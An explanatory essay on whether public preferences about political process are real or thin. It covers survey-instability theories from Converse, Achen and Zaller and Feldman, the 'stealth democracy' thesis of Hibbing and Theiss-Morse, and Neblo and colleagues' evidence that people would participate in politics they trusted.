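# Thin and unstable public preferences about political process

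## What a preference about process is, and how it can be thin

In political science, a process preference is a view about how a society should make its decisions and who should make them. A policy preference is a view about what the decision should be. Suppose a block of flats has a leaking roof. Whether to replace the roof this year or patch it again is a question of policy. Whether the owners should vote on it, elect a committee to decide or leave it to a surveyor is a question of process. An owner may have a firm opinion about the roof and none about who should decide. The national equivalents of these three processes are a referendum, a parliament and a body of independent experts.

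A process preference is usually a coarse view about who should decide and in whose interest. John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argue in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that people want fair government they need not watch. In the part headed *The Processes People Want*, they say that few people have a preference about how many senators it should take to end a debate. Survey researchers came late to the subject. Åsa Bengtsson noted in *Citizens' Perceptions of Political Processes* (2012) that most surveys ask people how well the present system works and seldom ask how else they would like it to work. Research has grown quickly since, but Rikki Dean complained in *Conceptual Foundations of Political Process Preferences* (2022) that it borrows its concepts from work on policy preferences without much thought about whether they fit.

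It matters whether these coarse views are real, because people who disagree about religion or taxes may never agree on what to do but might still agree on a fair way to settle it, which gives the losers a reason to accept losing. Harms, Landwehr and colleagues (2020) express this hope in *Procedural Preferences, Self-Interest, and Communication*, where they say that agreement on the rules matters more when agreement on substance is out of reach. They also raise a worry, taken from the political scientists Terry Moe and Jack Knight, that a dispute about substance can become a dispute about rules, because every workable procedure favours some groups over others.

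The hope can also fail without any quarrel, if the agreement exists only in survey answers. Suppose eighteen of the twenty owners tick "agree" beside the statement that owners should vote on repairs. If most of them did so only because the survey offered that option, an owner who loses the vote and gets a bill for a new roof has no earlier commitment to voting that would give them a reason to accept the result. A thin preference is a stated preference that the person holds weakly, so it shifts with the wording of the question, the passage of time, the expected result or the cost. The political scientist Larry Bartels made a related distinction in *Is Popular Rule Possible?*, an essay for Brookings. He argued that citizens have meaningful values and beliefs, but not ones complete and coherent enough for a theory of democracy to start from.

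### Why the same person gives different answers

People often change their answers when they are asked the same survey question twice. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes Americans who answered the same questions about relations with Russia and government services in January and June 1980. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and chance alone would have produced about 30%. Political scientists have three main explanations for this instability, all developed using policy questions.

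The oldest explanation for thin preferences is that many people have no view. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse used a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, to follow American voters over four years. On a typical issue, about thirteen people in twenty stayed on the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the ten expected by chance. Answers from the first interview also predicted answers in the third as well as answers from the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second interview should have been the better predictor.

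Converse could explain this pattern plausibly only by dividing people into a core whose opinions never change and a remainder who answer as if tossing a coin. Taken literally, this means that if thirteen people in twenty stay on the same side, the core is only six, because half of the other fourteen would stay on the same side by chance. The model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in fields such as housing and electric power, where the core was less than 20% of the electorate. It fitted less well on other questions, and Converse allowed for a small "third force" of people who had really changed sides. He later called the coin-tossers' answers "non-attitudes", meaning survey answers from people who had no view on the question before the interviewer asked it.

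Imagine asking 1,000 people whether they agree that "Important issues should go to a referendum." Half of them hold fixed views, and 450 of these 500 agree. The other 500 answer by tossing a coin, so about 250 of them agree as well, which brings the total to about 700 people, or 70%. A year later, the same 450 agree, the other 500 toss their coins again, and the total is still about 70%. About half of the coin-tossers give a different answer the second time, but anyone comparing only the two totals would conclude that opinion had not changed.

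| | Agree in second survey | Disagree in second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Agree in first survey | 575 | 125 |
| Disagree in first survey | 125 | 175 |

So about 250 people switch sides, but the total stays the same because equal numbers switch each way. A third survey would not completely separate the two groups, because about 125 of the coin-tossers would have given the same answer all three times, just like the 500 people who meant it. The 70% figure also doesn't describe anybody's opinion very well. Among people with a view, 90% favour the statement, but only 45% of the whole population both hold a view and favour it.

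In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen argued that Converse had blamed respondents for inconsistency that came from the survey itself. He thought the questions and answer categories were vague, so a person with a steady opinion may answer differently on different days. For example, an owner who wants a vote on big repairs but not small ones must decide each time whether "repairs" means the roof or the doorbell. When Achen estimated the size of this measurement error and corrected the earlier findings for it, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. He also found only slight differences between groups of people in how well they understood the questions, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation. And he pointed out that Converse had reworded the questions for members of Congress because the simple versions were hard to answer, which weakens Converse's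 contrast between coherent politicians and a muddled public.

The table above fits Achen's account just as well. Suppose that all 1,000 people have fixed views, that about 783 of them favour referendums, and that each answer has roughly a 15% chance of not matching the person's view. This would produce the same table, with 70% agreement in both surveys and 250 people appearing to switch. Converse's account implies that half the public has no opinion, while Achen's implies that everyone has one and that support is higher than the surveys found.

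The dispute has lasted because it is hard to tell randomness in the measurement from randomness in the opinions themselves, as Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) explain in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*. Earlier researchers had mostly compared people who knew a lot about politics with people who knew little, and got mixed results. Freeder, Lenz and Turney used a narrower measure, whether a person could say which party or candidate stood on which side of the issue. They combined four economic questions into one scale, which ought to cancel much of the random error, and compared the same Americans' scores in 1972 and 1976. Among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, the correlation between the two scores was 0.88, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Among people who placed them correctly on none, it was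 0.36. They conclude that most of the instability is in the opinions, and that only about 20% to 40% of people hold stable views on many policy issues.

That is strong evidence against the idea that bad questions explain nearly everything, but it doesn't rule out measurement error. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) studied a format in which people choose between two options whose features the researchers vary at random. When the same pair came up twice, moments apart, people made the same choice only about 75% of the time, though hardly anyone changes their mind that quickly. The match with the invented table, where 750 people in 1,000 repeat themselves, is a coincidence. Clayton and her colleagues also found that this format produces more error than ordinary survey questions, so the 75% figure shouldn't be applied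 to a simple agree-or-disagree item.

Zaller and Feldman summed up the debate as one between vague minds and vague questions in an earlier version of their argument, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987). They proposed that the trouble was instead conflicted minds. In their theory, most people have reasons for favouring each side of most issues, which the theory calls considerations. Which considerations come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to think of those they have thought about recently. Their answer is an average of whatever came to mind, which may be a single thought if they are hurried.

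Direct evidence about these considerations comes from a 1987 study that interviewed 457 Americans in May and 360 of them again in June. Some respondents had to say, just after answering, what had gone through their minds. Between 36% and 48% of them showed some sign of ambivalence, meaning they held real considerations on both sides. Others had to think aloud before answering, and about 75% of them showed some sign of ambivalence. One teacher argued firmly in May for more government spending because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher need not have been confused on either day, or even aware of a conflict.

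Question order can do the same thing to a whole sample. Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When the interviewer first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, 73% were willing. The earlier question had made people think about fairness between the two countries, which is a consideration about procedure.

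None of these people has changed their mind. The coin-tosser had no opinion to change, the person facing a vague question still thinks what they thought, and the teacher may hold all the same considerations as before, with a different one now coming to mind first. Someone who has really changed their mind keeps to the new side in later interviews, and often an event explains the change. It takes at least three interviews to begin to distinguish such a change from noise. Zaller and Feldman report that in panels with three and five rounds of interviews, almost all the instability appears to come from random variation.

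The three explanations have very different consequences for the hope of agreement on procedure. If the answers are non-attitudes, there is little agreement to build on. If they are stable views badly measured, the agreement is real and may be wider than it looks. If they reflect ambivalence, the agreement is real when the right considerations come to mind, but someone who has just lost a vote probably won't be thinking about them.

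Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, is another fault of surveys, but it doesn't make answers look unstable. If 500 people who always say yes took the place of the 500 coin-tossers, agreement would rise to 95%, and nobody would switch. Researchers usually check for this bias by including pairs of statements where a person with a consistent view has to agree with one and disagree with the other. Achen could use two such pairs in Converse's data. They had the highest corrected correlations in the set, so he thought acquiescence bias was unlikely to explain the stability he had found.

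Questions about process probably fare worse than questions about policy on most of these counts. Bengtsson, who tested this on Finnish survey data, expected more random answers and larger wording effects because the subject is complex and far from most people's daily thoughts. She was less sure about ambivalence. Arguments for and against any way of deciding are easy to think of, but they can pull a person in two directions only if that person has met them. If Freeder and his co-authors are right that stable opinions go with knowing where the parties stand, opinions about process may also be less stable because the parties take no clear position on many procedural questions.

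Unstable preferences can still follow patterns. For *Tool or trap?*, Dean interviewed British citizens and officials who took part in public participation schemes, and had them sort statements by how much they agreed with them. He reports that their preferences were conflicted at the core and depended on context, yet fell into patterns that theory could predict and that other studies had also found.

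### Four tests of depth

A single survey question cannot show how deep a process preference goes. Researchers can test the preference by rewording the question, asking it again later, showing people who wins under the procedure, or making them give up something else they value to get it. Failing each test means something different, and often means less than it seems to.

To test consistency across questions, a researcher asks about the same issue in several forms, reverses the statements, or makes people choose between procedures instead of approving them one at a time. An owner fails the test by agreeing both that owners should vote on repairs and that repairs are best left to the surveyor. Neither answer can then stand alone as a measure of what the owner wants, but the owner may still have a preference. The owner may want a vote on whether to mend the roof and want the surveyor to decide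 how, a sensible arrangement that neither statement describes. Or the owner may never have connected the two beliefs. Converse took this view of Americans who endorsed freedom and tolerance in general but not in particular cases. He argued that they held both opinions sincerely and had not seen that one bore on the other.

Testing stability over time requires a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once. Two polls of different people could both produce the 70% in the example even if many individuals had changed their minds. If someone's answer changes, researchers shouldn't treat it as a lasting position, but they still can't tell which of the three explanations is right. The person may also have learned something, such as a supporter of referendums who turned against them after watching one go badly. Nor does a stable answer prove that someone has a lasting position, because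 people who say yes to everything also give stable answers.

Whether a preference about process is independent of results depends on why the person supports the procedure. Support is instrumental if it rests on what the procedure is likely to produce, and intrinsic if it rests on the belief that the procedure is right in itself. To tell the two apart, researchers vary outcome favourability, which is how far a person expects the procedure to give the result they want, or sees that it has. Harms and colleagues used money to do this. They put people in groups of three, gave each person a sum, and let them choose how the group would decide between keeping the sums as they were and sharing everything equally. The options were a majority vote or a decision by one member picked at random.

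Say the three hold 2, 4 and 18 units. If everyone acts on self-interest, a vote gives each member 8. The richest member does better with the random pick, which offers a one-in-three chance of keeping 18 and is worth a little over 11 on average. Participants made self-interested choices more often when they knew how much the others held, but a substantial share stuck to majority voting whatever they stood to gain or lose.

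People who drop a procedure once they expect to lose by it have shown that their support was instrumental, but it may still have been strong. An owner may campaign for years for a vote on the roof because she has counted her supporters and knows she will win. Her preference would pass both of the earlier tests, but it gives no grounds for the hope described above, which depends on people accepting a procedure when it goes against them.

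In the same experiment, the member with 18 units who chooses a vote gives up a little over 3 units on average. A test of how well a preference endures measures how much people will give up before they abandon it. Nearly everyone has a limit. An owner may prefer a vote, but not if it means six evening meetings, and someone else may give up a fair procedure to keep a job. When people abandon a preference at a given level of sacrifice, something else mattered more to them at that level, so the main finding is how large the sacrifice was.

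Survey researchers often have to rely on hypothetical trade-offs, in experiments of the kind that Clayton and colleagues examined, where people weigh a democratic rule against, say, a better economy. Clayton and colleagues found that correcting for random error often makes the estimated effects stronger, but sometimes weakens or reverses them. So when people seem to give up a democratic rule for a modest gain, part of the reason may be that the survey measured their preference badly.

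## The stealth democracy view: people want fair government they need not watch

The best-known argument that people hold firm views about process comes from Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, two political scientists at the University of Nebraska. *Public Assessments of People and Politicians*, a chapter of their book *Stealth Democracy* (2002), reports a national survey in which 78% of Americans said that the American people did not have enough power. Only 5% said that about the federal government. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue that most people have no wish to take part in government, and ask for more power mainly to stop politicians from profiting at their expense. They disagree with the usual reading among commentators, which was that Americans would like to govern themselves and would accept representatives only as mouthpieces.

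The name comes from the stealth bomber, which everyone knows exists but ordinary radar rarely detects. Stealth democracy is government by unselfish decision makers, with procedures that stay out of sight and require little of citizens. People would still want a way to hold the government to account on the rare occasions when they cared enough to try. Theiss-Morse (2002), in *The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy*, calls this "latent representation", in which officials understand ordinary people without needing instructions and take any request very seriously. In the block of flats, this would suit an owner who never goes to meetings but wants to know she could call one.

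### The focus groups and the survey

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse held eight focus groups in places from New England to California in 1997, and Gallup ran their national survey in the spring of 1998. Several people in the focus groups blamed themselves for staying out of politics. One woman had gone to a city council meeting because a class required it, and once she no longer had to go, she stayed home and watched *Wheel of Fortune*. Another said she was lazy and would not volunteer for anything after she left the room. A man asked how many people who said they had no time still made time to watch the hospital drama *ER*.

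These remarks make it harder to believe that many people would take part in politics if it were easier, but they don't show how many Americans feel the same way. Muhlberger (2018), in *Stealth Democracy: Authoritarianism and Democratic Deliberation*, objects that Hibbing and Theiss-Morse did no rigorous content analysis, which would mean classifying and counting what participants said. Without a count, readers can't tell whether the quoted remarks were typical.

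One of the survey's main questions asked people to place themselves on a scale from the people making every political decision to elected officials making them all. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse (2002), in *Attitudes toward Specific Processes*, call this scale misleading because each end combines something people like with something they dislike. Rule by the people gets rid of selfish politicians but takes up everyone's time, while rule by officials leaves people in peace but keeps the selfish politicians in charge. On the whole, people put themselves right in the middle, but that doesn't necessarily mean they want to share the work with officials.

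An owner in the block of flats might face the same problem:

| Who decides on repairs | Risk that someone profits | Evenings she gives up each year |
|---|---|---|
| All the owners | Low | 12 |
| The owners and a committee together | Medium | 6 |
| The committee | High | 0 |
| A surveyor with no stake in the work | Low | 0 |

The survey's scale had only the equivalents of the top three rows. An owner who dislikes both profiteering and meetings may choose to share decisions with the committee, even though the surveyor would suit her better. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse admit that leaving out unselfish experts gave the false impression that people wanted to be more involved. They propose two scales instead, one for how much influence selfish elites have and one for how much ordinary people have to do.

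The flaw also limits the scale's value as evidence in their favour. An owner who wants to share decisions with the committee would give the same middle answer as one who would prefer the surveyor, so the result fits the stealth democracy and populist views equally well.

### How people who dislike politics come to demand more power

The argument starts from how little most people care about policy. In *The Benefits of Studying the Processes People Want*, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse (2002) say that each person cares about one or two issues at most. People want a healthy economy, low crime and good schools, but they have little interest in which policies produce them. Another of their chapters, *Policy Space and American Politics* (2002), reviews earlier research and concludes that satisfaction with government depends only partly on whether people get the policies they want.

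When Hibbing and Theiss-Morse presented the book at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the political scientist Catherine Rudder replied that one or two issues can be enough, because candidates often win elections at the margins, where issues matter. She agreed that most Americans take little day-to-day interest in politics but doubted that they care more about process than results.

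People who care about few policies also tend to assume that everyone else is like them. Psychologists call this false consensus. People treat their own attitudes as typical, so they overestimate how many others share them. In the 1998 survey, Theiss-Morse reports, 80% of people thought that Americans broadly agreed on the country's most important problem, but only 6.5% named crime, the most common answer. That figure depends partly on how finely the researchers sorted the answers. Counting crime and drugs as one problem, for example, would raise it, but it would have to be several times higher to show wide agreement.

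The owners of a building may all want a dry roof but disagree about whether to use slate or felt. An owner who assumes they all want the same roof may suspect, when the committee argues for three months, that a roofer is paying somebody. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse think that people judge Congress in much the same way. They assume that Americans already agree on the goals, so governing is just a matter of finding the best way to reach them, and any long quarrel must come from special interests. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse add that other people simply find political conflict unpleasant, whatever its cause.

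People who hold this view mostly want decision makers who can't profit from their position. *Should People Be Given the Processes They Want?* (2002), the part of the book on whether stealth democracy would be wise, calls them "empathetic, non-self-interested decision makers". It compares citizens to children who care less about winning a privilege than about stopping a brother or sister from getting it. According to *No Politics, Please*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of one of Hibbing's articles, he thinks the same idea explains why the Supreme Court is the most respected branch of American government, because people believe the justices gain nothing material from their decisions.

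The owner who suspects a bribe may well demand a vote of all the owners. She does not want to spend her evenings comparing roofing materials, but a vote would take the decision away from people she distrusts. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse think people demand popular power in national politics for the same reason, to check elites. This would explain a puzzle they describe in *Americans' Desire for Stealth Democracy* (2002), the book's central chapter. Two-thirds of Americans wanted ordinary citizens to have more input, at the expense of elected officials and institutions. Yet many Americans did not think their fellow citizens especially trustworthy, informed or competent, and people made clear that they would rather not be much involved themselves.

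Another possible explanation is that some people think most voters are badly informed but still believe voters have a right to decide, just as someone may believe in trial by jury without thinking much of jurors. Such support would be intrinsic. On Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's account, the support is instrumental and should fade once people trust those in charge.

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse found some encouragement for their theory in the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. About nine in ten Americans approved of President George W. Bush's performance, three in four approved of Congress, and trust in government reached its highest level in forty years. Approval rose even though government had become no more responsive to the public, and power had moved from Congress and the states to the president, the military and appointed officials. But the parties had mostly stopped quarrelling,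 and people believed that politicians were working for a common purpose. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse accept that patriotism was the main cause, which makes this a weak test of their theory, though it does show that approval can rise while accountability falls.

### The four stealth items

To measure support for stealth democracy, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse included four statements in the 1998 survey, which researchers now call the stealth items. Theiss-Morse gives these results:

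| Statement, in shortened form | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Elected officials should stop talking and take action on important problems | 86% |
| What people call compromise is really selling out on one's principles | 60% |
| Government would run better if successful business people made the decisions | Nearly a third |
| Government would run better if independent, unelected experts made the decisions, and not politicians or the people | About the same |

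Nearly half agreed with at least one of the last two statements. Theiss-Morse considers this the striking result. If Americans were eager to govern themselves, she argues, they should have rejected both ideas outright, because neither business people nor unelected experts would have to answer to the public.

About two-thirds of people did not agree that experts should decide, and about the same share did not agree that business people should. Slightly more than half agreed with neither, so support for unelected rule was a large minority view. The claim that most people want stealth democracy therefore depends heavily on the statements about talking and compromise, which don't specify who should hold power. For example, someone could agree with those statements because they want officials to stop talking and carry out the result of a recent referendum.

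Hibbing and Theiss-Morse also combined the answers and found that 93.5% of people held at least one of three stealth beliefs and 76% held two or more. The three beliefs are apparently impatience with debate, dislike of compromise, and support for either kind of unelected decision maker. The 93.5% figure is high mainly because 86% agreed that officials should stop talking, which left little for the other two beliefs to add.

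A rough calculation shows that the three beliefs are only loosely related. If holding one made a person no more likely to hold another, then with 86%, 60% and 47% agreeing, about 3% would hold none (0.14 × 0.40 × 0.53), about 97% at least one, and about 72% two or more. The real figures are fairly close to these, so they are weak evidence that people have one coherent outlook called stealth democracy. Many may hold a mixture of separate complaints about politics.

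Agreeing with any of the four statements also counts as support for stealth democracy, which leaves the results open to acquiescence bias. This is one reason why the political scientist Michael Neblo and his co-authors later tested the items against four reversed statements. The low agreement about experts and business people suggests that few respondents said yes to everything. But acquiescence could still have raised all four figures somewhat, and the 86% result is especially suspect because the statement sounds like common sense.

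### When a chance to speak makes people angrier

Reformers often argue that people accept a decision more readily if they have had a say in it. Good evidence from courts supports this. Theiss-Morse describes research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and his colleagues on people who had appeared in an Illinois traffic and misdemeanour court. Those who felt they had been able to make their case thought the judge's decision more legitimate, and accepted it more readily even when they lost.

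A traffic court judge normally has nothing to gain from the verdict, but most Americans think politicians do gain from their decisions. Theiss-Morse argues that this changes the effect of speaking to them. She imagines a woman called Jane who can make a decision that benefits herself at your expense. If Jane never hears from you, you can tell yourself she didn't know what you wanted. But if you plead with her first and she still decides in her own favor, you know she understood and went ahead anyway.

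In an experiment by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, some people could tell a self-interested decision maker what they wanted before the decision, and others could not. Those who had spoken were much more upset afterwards with both the outcome and the process. Theiss-Morse concludes that more public consultation would probably make people more frustrated with government and less inclined to think it legitimate.

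That conclusion depends on two further assumptions. Politicians must seem as selfish to the public as the decision maker in the experiment did to the participants, and being consulted by a politician must feel like pleading with Jane. The survey evidence on distrust supports the first assumption reasonably well. The second is less certain because the experiment gave people a voice but no power over the decision, so it can't show how they would react to a referendum, where citizens decide. The two sets of findings are consistent if a chance to speak helps when people trust the listener but distrust makes it harmful.

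### What people are clear about

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse write that many people have vague policy preferences and "crystal-clear process preferences". Readers can easily mistake this for a claim that the public has worked out how it would like government to run, which would be the opposite of a thin preference.

The rest of the book rules out that second reading. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse call people "amazingly ignorant" of detailed procedure and see no reason why people should be anything else. People complain that special interests have too much influence, members of Congress live too well, and politicians bicker and sell out. These simple complaints are all about decision makers looking after themselves. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse describe the public as hypersensitive to that possibility, and they think this much is clear.

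A clear aversion can rule out some procedures without settling which of the rest a person prefers. An owner who is certain that nobody should take a commission from the roofer rejects the present committee, but she could still accept a vote of all the owners, a new committee that publishes its accounts, or the surveyor. She may hold the same view about commissions for twenty years and give a different answer about the surveyor each time she is asked. On this reading, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse can be right about how strongly people feel even if people's answers about referendums and experts remain thin.

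Agreement of this kind is also easy. Hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that leaders should enrich themselves, so nearly everyone can share the aversion to self-serving leaders without having decided how government should work. People may also disagree about what counts as selfish. If a committee member with bad knees wants the lift repaired first, one flat owner may see a reasonable need while another thinks he is using the committee for his own ends. A survey conducted in one season of 1998 also could not show whether even this aversion lasts.

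Some evidence suggests that feelings about process matter. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse (2001), in *Process Preferences and American Politics*, compared how people thought government worked with how they wanted it to work. The size of the gap helped explain how much they approved of government and how willing they were to comply with its decisions. This suggests that the answers are more than noise, since random answers would not predict these attitudes. The finding is weaker evidence about causes, because people who already dislike the government may describe its procedures as further from the ideal. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse do not claim that process explains whether people take part in politics in the usual ways, or which of the two main parties they vote for.

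### Where the data stop

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are unusually frank about how much of their case is interpretation. They say they stayed close to the data when reporting what people thought of government and of one another. In the chapter that combines those findings into an account of stealth democracy, they describe taking "interpretational liberties" with "admittedly circumstantial data". In the epilogue, they concede that the evidence is "not ironclad" and that they probably stated their arguments too boldly. They add, fairly, that the populist reading is also an interpretation.

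In the surveys, most people thought the public had too little power, disliked debate and compromise, and saw a consensus that did not exist. The stealth democracy interpretation is that people want more public power only as a check, and that those who would accept experts want them because experts seem unselfish. None of the stealth items measures either motive. Muhlberger argues that agreeing with these items does not show that people want to keep any control over their leaders. He thinks many who agree may hold authoritarian attitudes, by which he means a belief that people should defer to authority without good reasons.

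*Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?* (2022) makes the objection more directly. Researchers had often repeated that stealth democrats want leaders who care about the common good, but according to the article, no known study had tested this claim. Its November 2018 survey asked 1,500 Americans about leaders who would "bend the rules for supporters" and act aggressively against opponents. Many people who wanted government without debate or compromise were willing to support such leaders. They may have wanted someone to win the argument for them rather than a neutral manager. The article acknowledges that American politics had changed a great deal since 1998, so this finding can't establish what the original respondents meant. It does show that the same answers can come from people with much less benign motives.

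The theory can also easily explain either result about experts. Support for government by experts would suggest that people want unselfish rule, while opposition could mean they suspect that experts are selfish too. Theiss-Morse acknowledges that people find it hard to picture elites who don't serve themselves, and she presents the two statements about business people and experts as an attempt to help them do so. A better test would describe the same expert to everyone and change only whether the expert could profit. VanderMolen later retested the support for experts, but the 1998 survey could not separate trust in expertise from trust in independence.

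Hibbing and Theiss-Morse have since changed both their questions and their emphasis. In *Who Do the People Want to Govern?* (2021), they and two colleagues say that research on process relies largely on four items that "are not up to the task", and they develop more than fifty new ones. They now argue that people want elites to keep making the important decisions, but only after those elites understand the problems that ordinary people face. Their 2002 account already included empathy alongside the demand for unselfishness, but the newer version sets a higher standard for officials, because an official with no personal stake in a decision could still fail to learn about the problems of the people it affects.

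### Whether people should get what they want

In *Stealth Democracy*, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse say that government by unselfish elites is neither feasible nor a good idea, so the book does not recommend it. They also say that the popular alternatives, such as more voluntary associations or more public deliberation, are no better and may be worse.

Part of that complaint is about what happens when people talk. Most people choose company that already agrees with them, and Theiss-Morse cites an experiment in which discussion among like-minded students widened the gap between the prejudiced and the unprejudiced. On a seven-point scale, unprejudiced students became about half a point less prejudiced, and prejudiced students about a point and a half more so. Meetings that bring opponents together have other problems. She cites Jane Mansbridge's study of New England town meetings, where confident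 speakers dominated and others felt too inferior to speak. A farmer told Mansbridge that many people on his road stayed away for that reason.

This evidence counts against the idea that any participation will do people good, but it doesn't show that all participation fails. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse think participation can help when the people involved already understand that others legitimately disagree with them and that this disagreement makes democratic decisions slow and frustrating.

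They argue that stealth democracy itself rests on a mistake. People think the common good would be obvious if selfishness disappeared, but people of good will disagree about it. Even in a country run by well-meaning managers, somebody would have to argue about whether to choose lower taxes or better hospitals. It would also be very hard to stop officials from ever seeming self-interested, particularly while they kept their rights to free speech. The pair worry that people would happily leave government to run itself if they could, and that suspicion of politicians is the main thing stopping them.

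The two authors lean towards different remedies when they write separately. In *How to Make Congress Popular* (2002), Hibbing argues that giving people more voice and more open procedures would make Congress less popular, because the real problem is that people do not trust its members to put self-interest aside. He favours limits on what members can gain from office: campaign finance reform, term limits, lower pay and a barrier between legislators and lobbyists. The Wilson Quarterly reports that he is not optimistic that these would help much, because people would still assume the worst about honest disagreement.

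Theiss-Morse considers similar limits but doubts that they could work, because cutting off everything that special interests offer politicians would almost certainly breach the Constitution. She doesn't think the country should simply put up with unpopular government, because unpopularity can frighten politicians away from difficult problems, discourage good candidates from running and make people less likely to obey the law. She wants schools to teach students that Americans care about different things and disagree for legitimate reasons, and to let them try to reach agreement in simulations. She would like more people to take part in politics, but she thinks that pushing them into a system they believe is rigged would only frustrate them further.

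Her remedy raises the question of how deep the preference for stealth democracy goes. If lessons about disagreement can make people more patient with debate, then some of their impatience comes from a false belief about what other people want and should weaken when they learn the truth. Yet she and Hibbing also argue in the book that the wish to avoid politics is deep and would survive almost any repair to the system. Both claims could be true of the same person. An owner who learns that her neighbours honestly disagree about slate and felt may stop suspecting a bribe but still not want to come to the meeting.

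## The opposing view: people would take part in politics they trusted

A rival theory predicts the opposite: that owner is more likely to come to the meeting once she stops suspecting a bribe. In *Who Wants To Deliberate* (2010), Neblo, Esterling and colleagues argue that many Americans avoid politics because they think it is corrupt and feel powerless in it, and that they would take part if they thought someone would listen. Their evidence mostly concerns deliberative forums, organised sessions where citizens discuss a public question with one another or with officials.

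Sceptics point out that few people go to existing public meetings. The American judge Richard Posner thought this was decisive, and argued that nobody would have to pay voters to spend a day discussing politics if it were worthwhile. Neblo and colleagues reply that current attendance doesn't show who would come if invited. They cite a survey in which 85% of people who had not been to a meeting about public issues said nobody had ever invited them to one.

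### One question, two opposite predictions

A person has nonseparable preferences when what they want on one question depends on the answer to another. For example, an American who likes the two parties to share power will want a senator from the party that doesn't hold the presidency. If a survey asks which party this voter wants in the Senate without mentioning the president, their answer may change at the next election even though their views have not.

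Neblo and colleagues point out that the wish to take part in politics is nonseparable in both theories because it depends on how corrupt politics seems. In Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's account, people get involved reluctantly, to stop politicians from profiting, so they would participate less if politics became cleaner. In the rival account, corruption drives people away, so they would participate more.

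In the block of flats, two owners might both suspect the committee of taking commissions. One goes to every meeting to keep watch, and would stop going if an honest committee took over. The other stays at home because she thinks the committee has already made up its mind, but she would go to meetings if she lived under an honest one. Both complain about the committee and want the owners to have more power over it, so telling them apart requires asking what they would do if the committee changed.

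In September 2008, Neblo and colleagues asked 404 Americans whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved in politics if self-serving officials and powerful special interests had less influence. They then asked the same question about what would happen if these groups had more influence.

| Pattern of answers | Theory that predicts it | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| More interested if politics were less corrupt | Neblo and colleagues | 62% |
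| Less interested if politics were less corrupt | Stealth democracy | 8% |
| Same answer to both questions | Neither | 30% |

They then asked the same pair of questions about sessions where citizens discuss important issues with their member of Congress. This time, more than eleven people fitted the researchers' theory for every one who fitted stealth democracy.

Random answers can't explain a result this lopsided. Someone answering at random is as likely to produce the stealth pattern as its opposite. So even if all of the 8% answered at random, only about another 8% would have landed in the larger group by chance, leaving 54% in that group whose answers weren't random.

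The way the questions were asked is a bigger problem. Everyone saw both on the same screen, with the question about less corruption first. A person who has just said "more interested" may feel that the opposite question calls for the opposite answer. People may also have said they would be more interested in cleaner politics simply because they approve of it. And there was no "no difference" option, so people whose interest would not change had to choose a side. The 62% therefore probably overstates how many people would behave differently. But for the stealth account to be true of most Americans, these faults would have to have caused more than 40% of the public to be misclassified, which seems unlikely.

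### Interest in an imaginary forum

Two years earlier, in the summer of 2006, the same team had asked a national sample how interested they would be in taking part in a forum, randomly varying its description. The session could last an hour or a day, take place online or in person, and cover immigration or just "important issues". Some versions included a local official or the person's member of Congress, and some offered $25.

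Across all the versions, 27% of people said they would be extremely interested, 27% quite interested and 29% somewhat interested. Neblo and colleagues emphasise the combined figure of 83%, which falls to 54% without the people who were only somewhat interested.

People were about as interested in a session lasting a day as in one lasting an hour. Neblo and colleagues suggest that people may not mind giving up the time, or may have been unable to imagine what giving it up would be like. The second explanation seems more likely, because the offer of $25 raised interest by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. If that amount affected people's interest, the loss of a whole day would surely affect it too when they were considering a real invitation.

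The researchers asked the 17% with little or no interest why they felt that way, and people could give more than one reason. The most common reason, given by 42%, was that they did not know enough. Other reasons were that they were too busy (31%), that they disliked conflict (29%), and that the session would not lead to a binding decision (26%). Only 15% said they had no interest in politics, and 4% said that everyone already knows what to do.

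The last figure is hard to reconcile with Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's view that people see debate as pointless because they assume everyone agrees. Their claim that people dislike conflict fits the figure better. But 60% of the people who said they avoided conflict were willing to join a discussion with their member of Congress when Neblo and colleagues offered them one.

### A real invitation from a member of Congress

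That offer was part of a field experiment in the summer and early autumn of 2006. The team invited random samples of people in 13 congressional districts to discuss immigration online with their representative. People had to read background material, answer four surveys and log on for an hour at a fixed time.

Of those invited, 65% agreed in principle to attend a session. The researchers randomly assigned some of these people to a session, and 34% of those assigned turned up. If everyone who agreed had received a place, about 22% of those invited would have attended (0.65 × 0.34). The invited people belonged to a panel that answers surveys regularly, so attendance would probably have been lower in a sample of the whole public.

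Afterwards, 95% of those who took part agreed that such sessions were very valuable to democracy, and 96% said they would be interested in another on a different issue. Whether they agreed with their representative about immigration made almost no difference. Theiss-Morse had predicted that more consultation would make people angrier, and these results count against that prediction. They don't test her argument directly, though, because everyone there had chosen to come and the sessions didn't end in a decision, so nobody saw the representative do the opposite of what they had asked for.

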